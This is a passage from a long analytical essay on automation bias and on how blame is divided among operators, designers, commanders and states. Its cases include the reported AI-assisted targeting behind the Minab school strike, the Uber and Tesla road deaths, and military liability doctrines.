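The plea of automation bias is much weaker for the commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings. A person who pleads the bias claims to have trusted the system and seen no reason to doubt it, but these commanders had been given a reason. CNN's sources said that the commanders wanted to save time and did not say that they trusted the data, so what looks like strong automation bias may have been something else. Someone who thinks a list may be wrong and uses it anyway because checking is slow has chosen to take a risk, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender's error rate.

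The commanders might answer that any large military produces constant warnings about old data, and that nobody could act on all of them. A general warning also does not identify which entry is wrong.

That answer works better for someone who approved a single target than for someone who approved the list. Suppose that 1% of the 1,000 first-day targets were wrong because of old data. An officer who approved one target had a one-in-a-hundred chance of approving a wrong one, which is easy to overlook. A commander who approved all 1,000 should have expected about ten wrong strikes. If comparing each target with a recent image took 15 minutes, checking them all would have taken 250 hours, or ten hours for a team of 25. These figures are invented, and a real check would take longer for some sites and miss some errors. But it would have to take many times longer before "expediency" became a good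 reason to skip it, at least for buildings that had been on a list for weeks.

If the warnings never reached the officer who approved the strike on the school, that officer has a stronger excuse. The officer would not have known of the problem, and superiors who did know would have withheld the warnings. The officer would then be closer to the untrained operator in the drone-boat case than to the trained one. The excuse could weaken if the missed note was visible to whoever reviewed the target, because failing to open a file marked "school" would be a fault like leaving the thermal camera closed. The Decoder's account leaves unclear where the note was and who could see it.

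Lawfare argued that the investigation should consider whether Hegseth's moves to dismantle the military's structures for reducing civilian harm contributed to the strike. If the people who would have caught the error had lost their jobs, the approving officer had less opportunity to avoid it. The people who made the cuts would have to show that they had replaced those checks with effective ones.

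### The UN mission and recklessness

The most serious public finding comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Most of its September 2026 report concerns Iran's own conduct. The panel used 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs and video, and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. This standard is much lower than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, and the report is not binding.

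The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. It did not find that the Americans knew the building was a school, but it did find that they had acted "wilfully", which it took to include recklessness. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". The mission said the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

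The mission therefore relied on the broader standard that the Red Cross commentary and the *Galić* case support. A court reading the Rome Statute strictly would probably require more.

Awareness is the difficult part of the finding, because a failure to verify a target does not show that anyone realised there was a serious risk. The US government had not answered the mission's requests for information and meetings in June, and the Pentagon's findings were secret. The mission stressed that the school was clearly identifiable, which is good evidence that a proper check would have prevented the strike but weaker evidence of what anyone was thinking. The more obvious the school was, the more likely it is that nobody looked at a recent picture of it, and people who never look may not notice the risk. The warnings CNN reported would be far better evidence of awareness if a prosecutor could show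 who received them.

The mission attributed this awareness to "the US". A finding against a state can combine what different people knew, but a criminal conviction requires one person with the necessary mental element. Suppose that one analyst knew the building was a school, a general knew the records were unreliable, and the officer who approved the strike knew neither. Together they knew enough to see the danger, but the analyst did not order the attack and the officer did not know about the risk. Only the general might have been reckless, depending on what the general knew and decided.

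Two early commentaries argued that the mission had not made its case well enough. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission found a reckless failure to verify the target but could have said more to make that finding convincing. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is more critical, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither commentary defends the strike. The public evidence easily supports negligence and makes recklessness plausible, especially for senior commanders, but nobody has yet shown that any named person was reckless.

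### The American response

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. He later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, which it is not known to have. In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, and cited an investigation. That denial does not rebut the mission's accusation that the United States was reckless, because recklessness does not require such a purpose. US officials have said that American forces comply with the laws of war.

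The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, even though commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual further review, in which analysts, generally from the DIA, examine all the intelligence about a strike. One source said this review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claims about an earlier attack on Iran's nuclear programme.

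The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, and no official finding or discipline seems to have become public since. After the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, by comparison, 16 people received administrative punishments. In mid-November, legal scholars were still examining how the United States could be held to account, among them Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. While the findings remain secret, the person who approved the strike cannot show publicly that they made every check the procedure required, even if they did. If they skipped one, the people who set the procedure can let suspicion rest on Maven.

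### Changes to Maven, and a false report about a ship

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

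Whether this helps depends on what the software checks against. Rechecking the same database would have found the same wrong entry. The Decoder mentions a more promising idea, which is to check automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That could catch a school that military records had missed, but it could also make people check less because they would assume the software had already done it.

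Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The evidence that AI targeting protects civilians is weak so far. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm. Hudson notes that software teams that exceed an agreed level of failure stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem, and he asks why the military has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after an error as grave as Minab.

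In another case from the same war, someone found the error before anyone used force. CNN reported in September that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was "entirely false" about the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the mistake was discovered, and one source said it had "almost started a war". Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, but CNN did not report how the analyst used the AI or what contrary evidence was available. The officers who sent the aircraft were relying on a colleague's report, and may not have known that AI was used to produce it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer,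 told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. Officers further up the chain can guard against this only if the report identifies which claims came from an AI system and whether anyone has checked them.

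## Two road deaths: how courts divided blame between user and designer

How a court would judge a weapon operator's deference to a machine is still largely theoretical. According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes over an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system by 2025. That doesn't rule out a court martial on a lesser charge, such as neglect of duty, but as far as is publicly known, the incidents described so far led at most to administrative punishment. Courts have dealt more openly with drivers who relied too much on a car's automation. Two American cases, one criminal and one civil, show how the law can treat the person at the wheel and the company that built the system.

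### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's experimental software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, much like an operator on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

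| Seconds before impact | Car and software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Software detects Herzberg but does not recognize a pedestrian | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see Herzberg | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, in case of a false alarm | Looking down |
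| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, but the software does not brake hard because it can no longer prevent the crash | Has not taken control |
| 0.02 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company used motorized dummies to train its human operators for that situation. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, that braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

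Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Her phone streamed a television show throughout, and earlier that evening she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

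*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, published by the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator in Vasquez's position would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash, which is still very little time for someone who has not been steering.

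### What the NTSB said about complacency

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor, along with poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

The evidence against Uber was substantial. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, retraining nine and dismissing the rest. Uber should have recognized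 from this that the problem went beyond one careless employee. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts the NTSB's point that so many uneventful trips wear down vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the agency then named Vasquez as the cause. He objects that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. The objection has some force, since the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber gave Vasquez that job and then removed the colleague who might have helped.

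But the television show was a separate matter, because almost anyone can leave a show off, even though nobody can watch an empty road with full attention for hours. Vasquez is in much the same position as the operator in the drone-boat case, who could not switch off a bias but could have opened the camera. Complacency may explain why streaming a show had come to feel safe, which is a reason for some leniency, but it does not show that she was unable to follow the phone rule.

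The NTSB's ranking of causes also has limited legal weight. The agency determines "probable cause" to help prevent future crashes, not to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

### One guilty plea

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision about charges to a neighbouring county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter, but she asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", so she thought the case against Vasquez needed more work. She wrote more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, which included findings about Uber's supervision.

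Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court can reclassify the felony as a misdemeanor. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

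The sentencing hearing came close to addressing whether deferring to the machine excuses or aggravates fault. Vasquez's lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The county attorney later called the sentence appropriate given "the mitigating and aggravating factors", but NHPR does not report which factors she meant. They may have included Uber's failures in mitigation and Vasquez's two earlier felony convictions in aggravation. Because the case ended in a plea agreement, no jury decided whether her inattention was a gross enough failure for negligent homicide.

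### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. In Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

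Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. McGee had reached an agreement earlier and was not a defendant at the trial. He pleaded no contest to careless driving, the Miami Herald reported.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design invited drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Their experts alleged three defects, according to Quimbee, a legal study service. Autopilot switched off if drivers kept their hands off the wheel for too long, but they could turn it back on at once by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access, yet drivers could use it on any road with lane markings. It also did not warn McGee or brake when it detected obstacles.

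Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, testified that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. She also said that drivers could not easily get to the critical warnings in the owner's manual, and that Tesla knew before the crash that drivers were ignoring the car's alerts (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyer said the name "Autopilot" was misleading (Michigan Public, 2025).

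Tesla had tried to end the case before trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in June 2025 because the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. McGee admitted that he had driven unsafely, but Bloom held that Tesla might still share the responsibility, especially since McGee had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash (Stempel, 2025). His testimony about trusting Autopilot too much therefore helped the plaintiffs connect its design to the crash. It also suited McGee, since it moved some of the blame to Tesla.

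In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla said that the case "was never about Autopilot" and that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla on appeal. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the safety features by keeping his foot on the accelerator and steering with one hand, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and the Chamber says the missing safeguards were not then standard. It adds that automatic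 braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for things that are not there, and that nobody has to warn drivers about a risk as obvious as distracted driving.

The point about the accelerator is strong against the claim that Autopilot should have braked, but weaker against the claim that drivers should not have been able to use Autopilot on that road. Without Autopilot, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road. The two sides disagree about whether such a restriction was realistic in 2019. Cummings testified that other carmakers already restricted their systems to suitable roads.

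The argument about obvious risks isn't convincing. Everyone knows it is dangerous to look away from the road, but it is much less obvious which hazards a self-steering car will fail to stop for, and McGee apparently guessed wrong.

Tesla has won similar cases. In 2023 a California jury cleared it over the death of a driver whose Model 3 left a highway at about 65 mph, according to Fasken's *The Verdict Is In* (2023). The argument about unsuitable roads would have had less force there, because a highway is closer to the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. But *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, from the US regulator NHTSA, concludes that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" to prevent crashes caused by inattentive drivers. It covers about two million Teslas built up to December 2023 and lists 467 incidents, in which 14 people died. Those numbers do not show how many of the drivers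 would have crashed without Autopilot.

### The damages and the appeal

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This award was a judgment on Tesla's own conduct, so the percentage did not apply to it. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the plaintiffs' entire losses, although the jury held it responsible for only a third of them.

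Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits the punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit was a multiple of the whole $129 million, in which case the full award would stand.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the 33% finding may be overturned.

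### A conviction and a percentage

In Arizona, only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The court had to decide whether she was guilty, and Uber's failures could be raised only in the argument about her sentence. The Florida jury could find the driver mostly at fault and the company partly at fault, and set a sum of money for each share.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because Uber also paid Herzberg's family a civil settlement. If the family had gone to trial instead, a jury might have assigned Uber a percentage of the fault, perhaps a larger one than Tesla's given what the NTSB found. Criminal cases can also have more than one defendant, so Polk could have recommended charges against Uber as well as Vasquez.

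Both drivers were looking away when they killed someone, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to a felony, while McGee faced only a careless driving charge, which is a traffic infraction in Florida, not a crime. The difference may be due to Uber having trained Vasquez and paid her to watch the road, which would fit the view that training and a special role aggravate fault. But authorities in different states made these decisions, so two cases can't establish that view.

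The civil case shows why evidence of overtrust can count more heavily against a designer than in favour of a user. A finding that many drivers stop paying attention is weak evidence about whether McGee could have looked up, but a designer builds for thousands of drivers and needs to know what most of them will do. Florida law reflects this by testing, among other things, whether a product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". By 2019, psychologists had been publishing on automation bias and complacency for over 20 years, so a carmaker would struggle to call overtrust unforeseeable.

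A designer's fault need not reduce the user's moral blame. The percentages a jury assigns must add up to 100, so giving more to the company means giving less to the driver, but moral blame has no fixed total. Vasquez's decision to stream a show would have been just as careless if Uber had kept two people in each car. Likewise, a weapon's bad design need not reduce its operator's blame.

### How ordinary people divide blame

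People seem to divide blame even when nobody asks for percentages. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 participants read short scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each scenario, a person and a machine acted independently, and either could break a norm or follow it. Participants blamed whichever had broken the norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and people. In the third study, blaming one of them more went with blaming the other less.

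This suggests that evidence of a machine's error could help an accused operator with a jury, whether or not it should. However, Vasquez was supervising the machine, as weapon operators do, and the scenarios deliberately left supervision out. They also specified who had broken a norm, which real trials often have to decide. For a weapon operator, there may be no norm until someone writes it down. An operator who skips a required camera check has clearly broken a norm, but an officer was arguably following one if his army told him to treat Lavender's output as an order.

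Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a case closer to war. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after screening. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, and a pilot who instead bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI system for others. People were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with such systems. The result bears more directly on commanders than on operators, because the human in the AI version is the general. The AI system also commits the crime deliberately, whereas Lavender and the Patriot made errors.

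A court cannot fine or imprison a machine, so blaming one punishes nobody. Kneer and Christen cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that manufacturers, owners and users could exploit this by shifting blame to their robots. The Florida jury avoided the problem by assigning all the responsibility to McGee and Tesla and none to Autopilot. The unpublished military inquiry into Minab reportedly lists "overreliance on AI" as a cause. Any inquiry with such a finding would likewise need to identify who relied on the AI and who arranged for them to do so.

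### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A weapon operator acts under orders, whereas McGee was free to stop the car and pick up his phone. Vasquez's position was closer to an operator's, because she worked under her employer's rules and had no say in the decision that left her working without a colleague. But she could have resigned, while a soldier who refuses a post may face punishment. An order to approve targets quickly can reduce an operator's blame in a way that nothing in either road case could.

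Weapon operators also don't choose the product. A driver can buy a different car or leave Autopilot off, but an armed force issues the system and decides how its operators will use it. This makes Florida's consumer test hard to apply. If the "consumer" is the armed force, which tested the system and knows its error rate, the system performed roughly as expected. If the consumer is the operator, who may know only that the system is usually right, the system could fail the test. Makers of military equipment also have legal protections that Tesla lacked.

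Weapons differ from cars most in that they can lawfully kill. When a car hits a pedestrian, something has gone wrong, but a missile that destroys its target may have worked as intended. Braking is usually the cautious choice for a driver, despite the risk of being hit from behind, while a Patriot crew that holds its fire may die. That second difference matters much less where no threat forces a quick decision, as with the suspected junior militants whom Lavender marked.

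Skitka's warning reduced commission errors, such as approving a wrong target, but not omission errors, which both road deaths involved. A trained operator who approves a wrong target may therefore have less excuse than either driver. A camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, and the NTSB published what it showed. Few families of people killed by a mistaken air strike could obtain a comparable record of the person who approved it.

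## Designers, commanders and states: who answers for a system that invites deference

The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which the driver had stopped looking at the road. A weapon console can also encourage its users to stop checking. Engineers, procurement officers and commanders make the choices that lead to this, possibly years before the operator sits down.

### Design features that discourage checking

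The most important choice is what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose a crew is too busy to respond to one proposed engagement in ten. A system that waits for approval drops those engagements, while a system that fires unless stopped carries them out. In an attack by 100 real missiles, waiting would let ten through. But in the Iraq campaign of 2003, the invented system that flags 90% of hostile tracks and 2% of friendly ones would have flagged about 8 missiles and 820 friendly aircraft. Waiting would then have let through about one missile and spared 82 aircraft. The right default depends on the base rate of hostile tracks, which commanders can estimate better than engineers. The Patriot works in either mode, so the people who deploy it are largely responsible for its default.

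One-click approval makes it easier to agree with the system than to check the evidence. If the console in the drone-boat case had automatically shown the thermal picture beside the approval button, nobody could have forgotten to open it. Operators might still have failed to take in what it showed, but the designer would have prevented one kind of error with almost no extra effort.

Operators who see a confidence score without reasons have no evidence to check before trusting it. If the Patriot's display had listed the missing IFF reply among its reasons for labelling the Tornado a missile, the crew might have realised that their own IFF query added no new evidence. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often fail to make people more careful, so a short list of the evidence the system has already used would probably help more than a persuasive summary.

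Old data can look as reliable as new data if the screen doesn't show its age, which may have happened with the records on the Minab school. The useful date is the day someone last verified a building's use, because a date that changed whenever technicians moved the records to a new database would make old information look new.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, observes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them. The operator's presence then becomes a reason to accept a less reliable system, even though automation bias may keep the operator from catching its errors.

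### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, who studied weapon interfaces, argued in a 2004 paper that automation bias is a particular problem when people must choose quickly among many options. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) added that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. They may come to feel that the computer made the decision, especially if the computer acts with little feedback and they regard it as an authority.

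One of Cummings's examples is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought such a friendly picture could make planning deaths feel more like a game. A more serious example is the display on the Vincennes, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic during a battle. She also writes that Patriot operators in Iraq had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so she may be counting only the time left after the system had decided to fire.

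The evidence for the moral buffer is thin. Cummings relies on Milgram's finding that people are more willing to hurt a victim who is out of sight, and on interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither shows that a weapon interface creates such a buffer for soldiers. The idea is still plausible, and it fits Skitka's finding that students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

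Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible. That conflicts with the common remedy of adding another reviewer. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no difference, which supports Cummings. A second person would probably help more if they looked at different evidence, such as a recent photograph, instead of the same screen.

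A moral buffer can make operators feel that the computer decided, but they still approved the strike, so the feeling is a poor excuse. It is a better reason to criticise whoever designed the interface, if they could have foreseen that operators would feel this way.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which harms that person but protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

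Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks. Operators had to infer it from another tank, were misled when that tank stayed full, and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. Managers had also ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". It also recommended better control-room design.

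Elish finds a subtler cause in how regulators certify autopilots. Under US standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had met its certification standard, so the failure could be attributed only to the pilots.

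Armed forces could make the same mistake when they test weapons. If they test the software alone and assume that an operator will catch its errors, every wrong engagement will look like the operator's failure. Testing the operator and software together would show how many errors get past both. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and operators follow half of its wrong proposals, 2% of cases will end in a wrong engagement, and whoever approves the system should have to defend that rate.

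Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people largely blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that months of inquiry had passed before the press reported the accidents.

The military cases only partly fit her idea. The RAF board blamed the Patriot's software, training and rules rather than its crew, and nobody was left with even a reprimand over Flight 655. The Army board's proposal to reprimand the tactical director after the F/A-18 shootdown fits better. In these cases, blame was at least as likely to fall on nobody as on the nearest person. A company facing a lawsuit may benefit from blaming a careless employee, but an armed force that investigates itself can find that everyone acted reasonably.

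### Does the designer's fault replace the operator's?

A foreseeable bias can shift blame from the operator to the designer or leave both to blame, depending on how much the design limited the operator's chance to check. If the console in the drone-boat case had no camera, the operator could not have looked, and the blame for not looking shifts to whoever left the camera out. If opening the picture took 80 of the 90 seconds, most of the blame shifts. But if the camera was one button away, the operator remains fully to blame for not pressing it. The designer is also to blame if they knew that many operators would not press it and could easily have shown the picture automatically.

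### Designers and manufacturers

A designer can be sure that some operators will sometimes follow wrong labels, but criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent about a particular crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wants the system to hit only soldiers has no such purpose. Heller suggests that a court could convict a programmer of aiding and abetting if the programmer knew about a flaw, but the purpose requirement is a problem for that suggestion, at least at the ICC. There would also have to be a crime to aid, and the operator's honest mistake may mean that there was none.

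Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise find it unclear when a developer's acts would amount to participation in a war crime. Automation bias has little to do with the clearest case, in which a developer intends the system to attack protected people. A more realistic case is a manager who learns from tests that the system mistakes fishing boats for drones and leaves this out of the manual to win a contract. The manager knows about a specific danger that the operators cannot discover. National laws on negligence or recklessness would suit that conduct better than the law of war crimes.

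The next difficulty is proving causation, as some invented figures show. Suppose operators follow 40 of every 100 wrong labels on the existing display, but would have followed only 15 on a better one that caused no new mistakes. The better display would have prevented 25 of the 40 mistaken attacks, so the chance that it would have prevented any given one is about 63%. That might satisfy a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

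The same reasoning makes it hard to blame a particular death on missing training. Skitka's warning cut commission errors by about a third. If a warning worked equally well on operators, it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of preventing a given error. Across 1,000 decisions, the people who left out the warning would almost certainly have caused some deaths, though nobody could show which ones.

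Scharf and Bazzy note that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked at the time of an attack if it has since changed, and that engineers typically know only part of a large program. An armed force could solve the first problem by keeping a copy of each version it uses.

American manufacturers also have a defence that Tesla could not use. The US Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the pressure of the water. The court held that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

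- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met those specifications.
- The manufacturer warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government is entitled to trade some safety for combat effectiveness, and that manufacturers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it anyway. The defence would often succeed for a console that invites deference, because the army may have asked for an automatic mode, and a government that has publicly promised to train its personnel about automation bias has little need to be warned about it. The defence would be less likely to succeed for the manager who hid the confusion between fishing boats and drones, because only the manufacturer knew about it.

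The defence makes most sense when officials weighed the design themselves. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the defence does not apply if they merely rubber-stamped the manufacturer's plans. Otherwise an official could defer to the manufacturer much as an operator defers to the machine, and the manufacturer could cite that approval to avoid liability.

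Families of foreign civilians killed in combat also have little chance of holding the designer of a misleading weapon display liable in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims. US law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended the same protection to the companies. Armed forces have more influence over designers because they can refuse to buy a system or demand changes, as the Navy did with the Aegis displays after Flight 655.

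### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems well suited to this problem. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the intent and knowledge usually required. A commander who had reports that operators were approving every label within seconds might easily meet it.

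Article 28 makes a commander liable only if someone else has committed a crime. Coco doubts that operators who lacked the required mental element because of automation bias have "committed crimes" for which a commander could answer. If an operator's honest mistake in trusting the system means that there was no war crime, the commander who tolerated that reliance may escape liability too.

This perversely makes commanders safer under Article 28 the more thoroughly they teach operators to defer. Operators who have learned to ask questions will sometimes have doubts, and if they fire anyway they may commit a crime for which their commander is responsible. That is less likely with operators who have learned to trust every label, because they will rarely have doubts.

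The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed a way round this, which Coco describes as a minority view. They suggest that "crime" here could simply mean a prohibited act, whether or not the person or machine that carried it out was culpable. They point out that commanders can be responsible without knowing who committed a crime or exactly how. They add that the duty to prevent a crime begins before all its elements are complete, and that it covers crimes for which the subordinate has an excuse.

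Their last point helps less than it seems to, because an honest mistake, unlike an excuse such as duress, means the operator never had the required intent. Coco adds that courts have not adopted the proposal, and that it depends on a disputed reading of Article 28. On that reading, the article creates a separate offence of neglecting one's duty, rather than a way of sharing responsibility for someone else's crime.

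Military law also allows for lesser charges. In the United States, Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, including negligent dereliction, even if no subordinate committed a crime. A commander whose duties included training operators could be court-martialed for failing to train them. The penalties are much lighter than for a war crime, but the charge more accurately describes what the commander did wrong.

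### States

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Bo and colleagues explain that this collective responsibility covers the conduct of anyone who acts on the state's behalf and the breach of any rule of the laws of war. It therefore covers breaches of the duty to verify targets, which the main treaties do not criminalise. In their 2022 report from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states recognised that a state is internationally responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including those that involve these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

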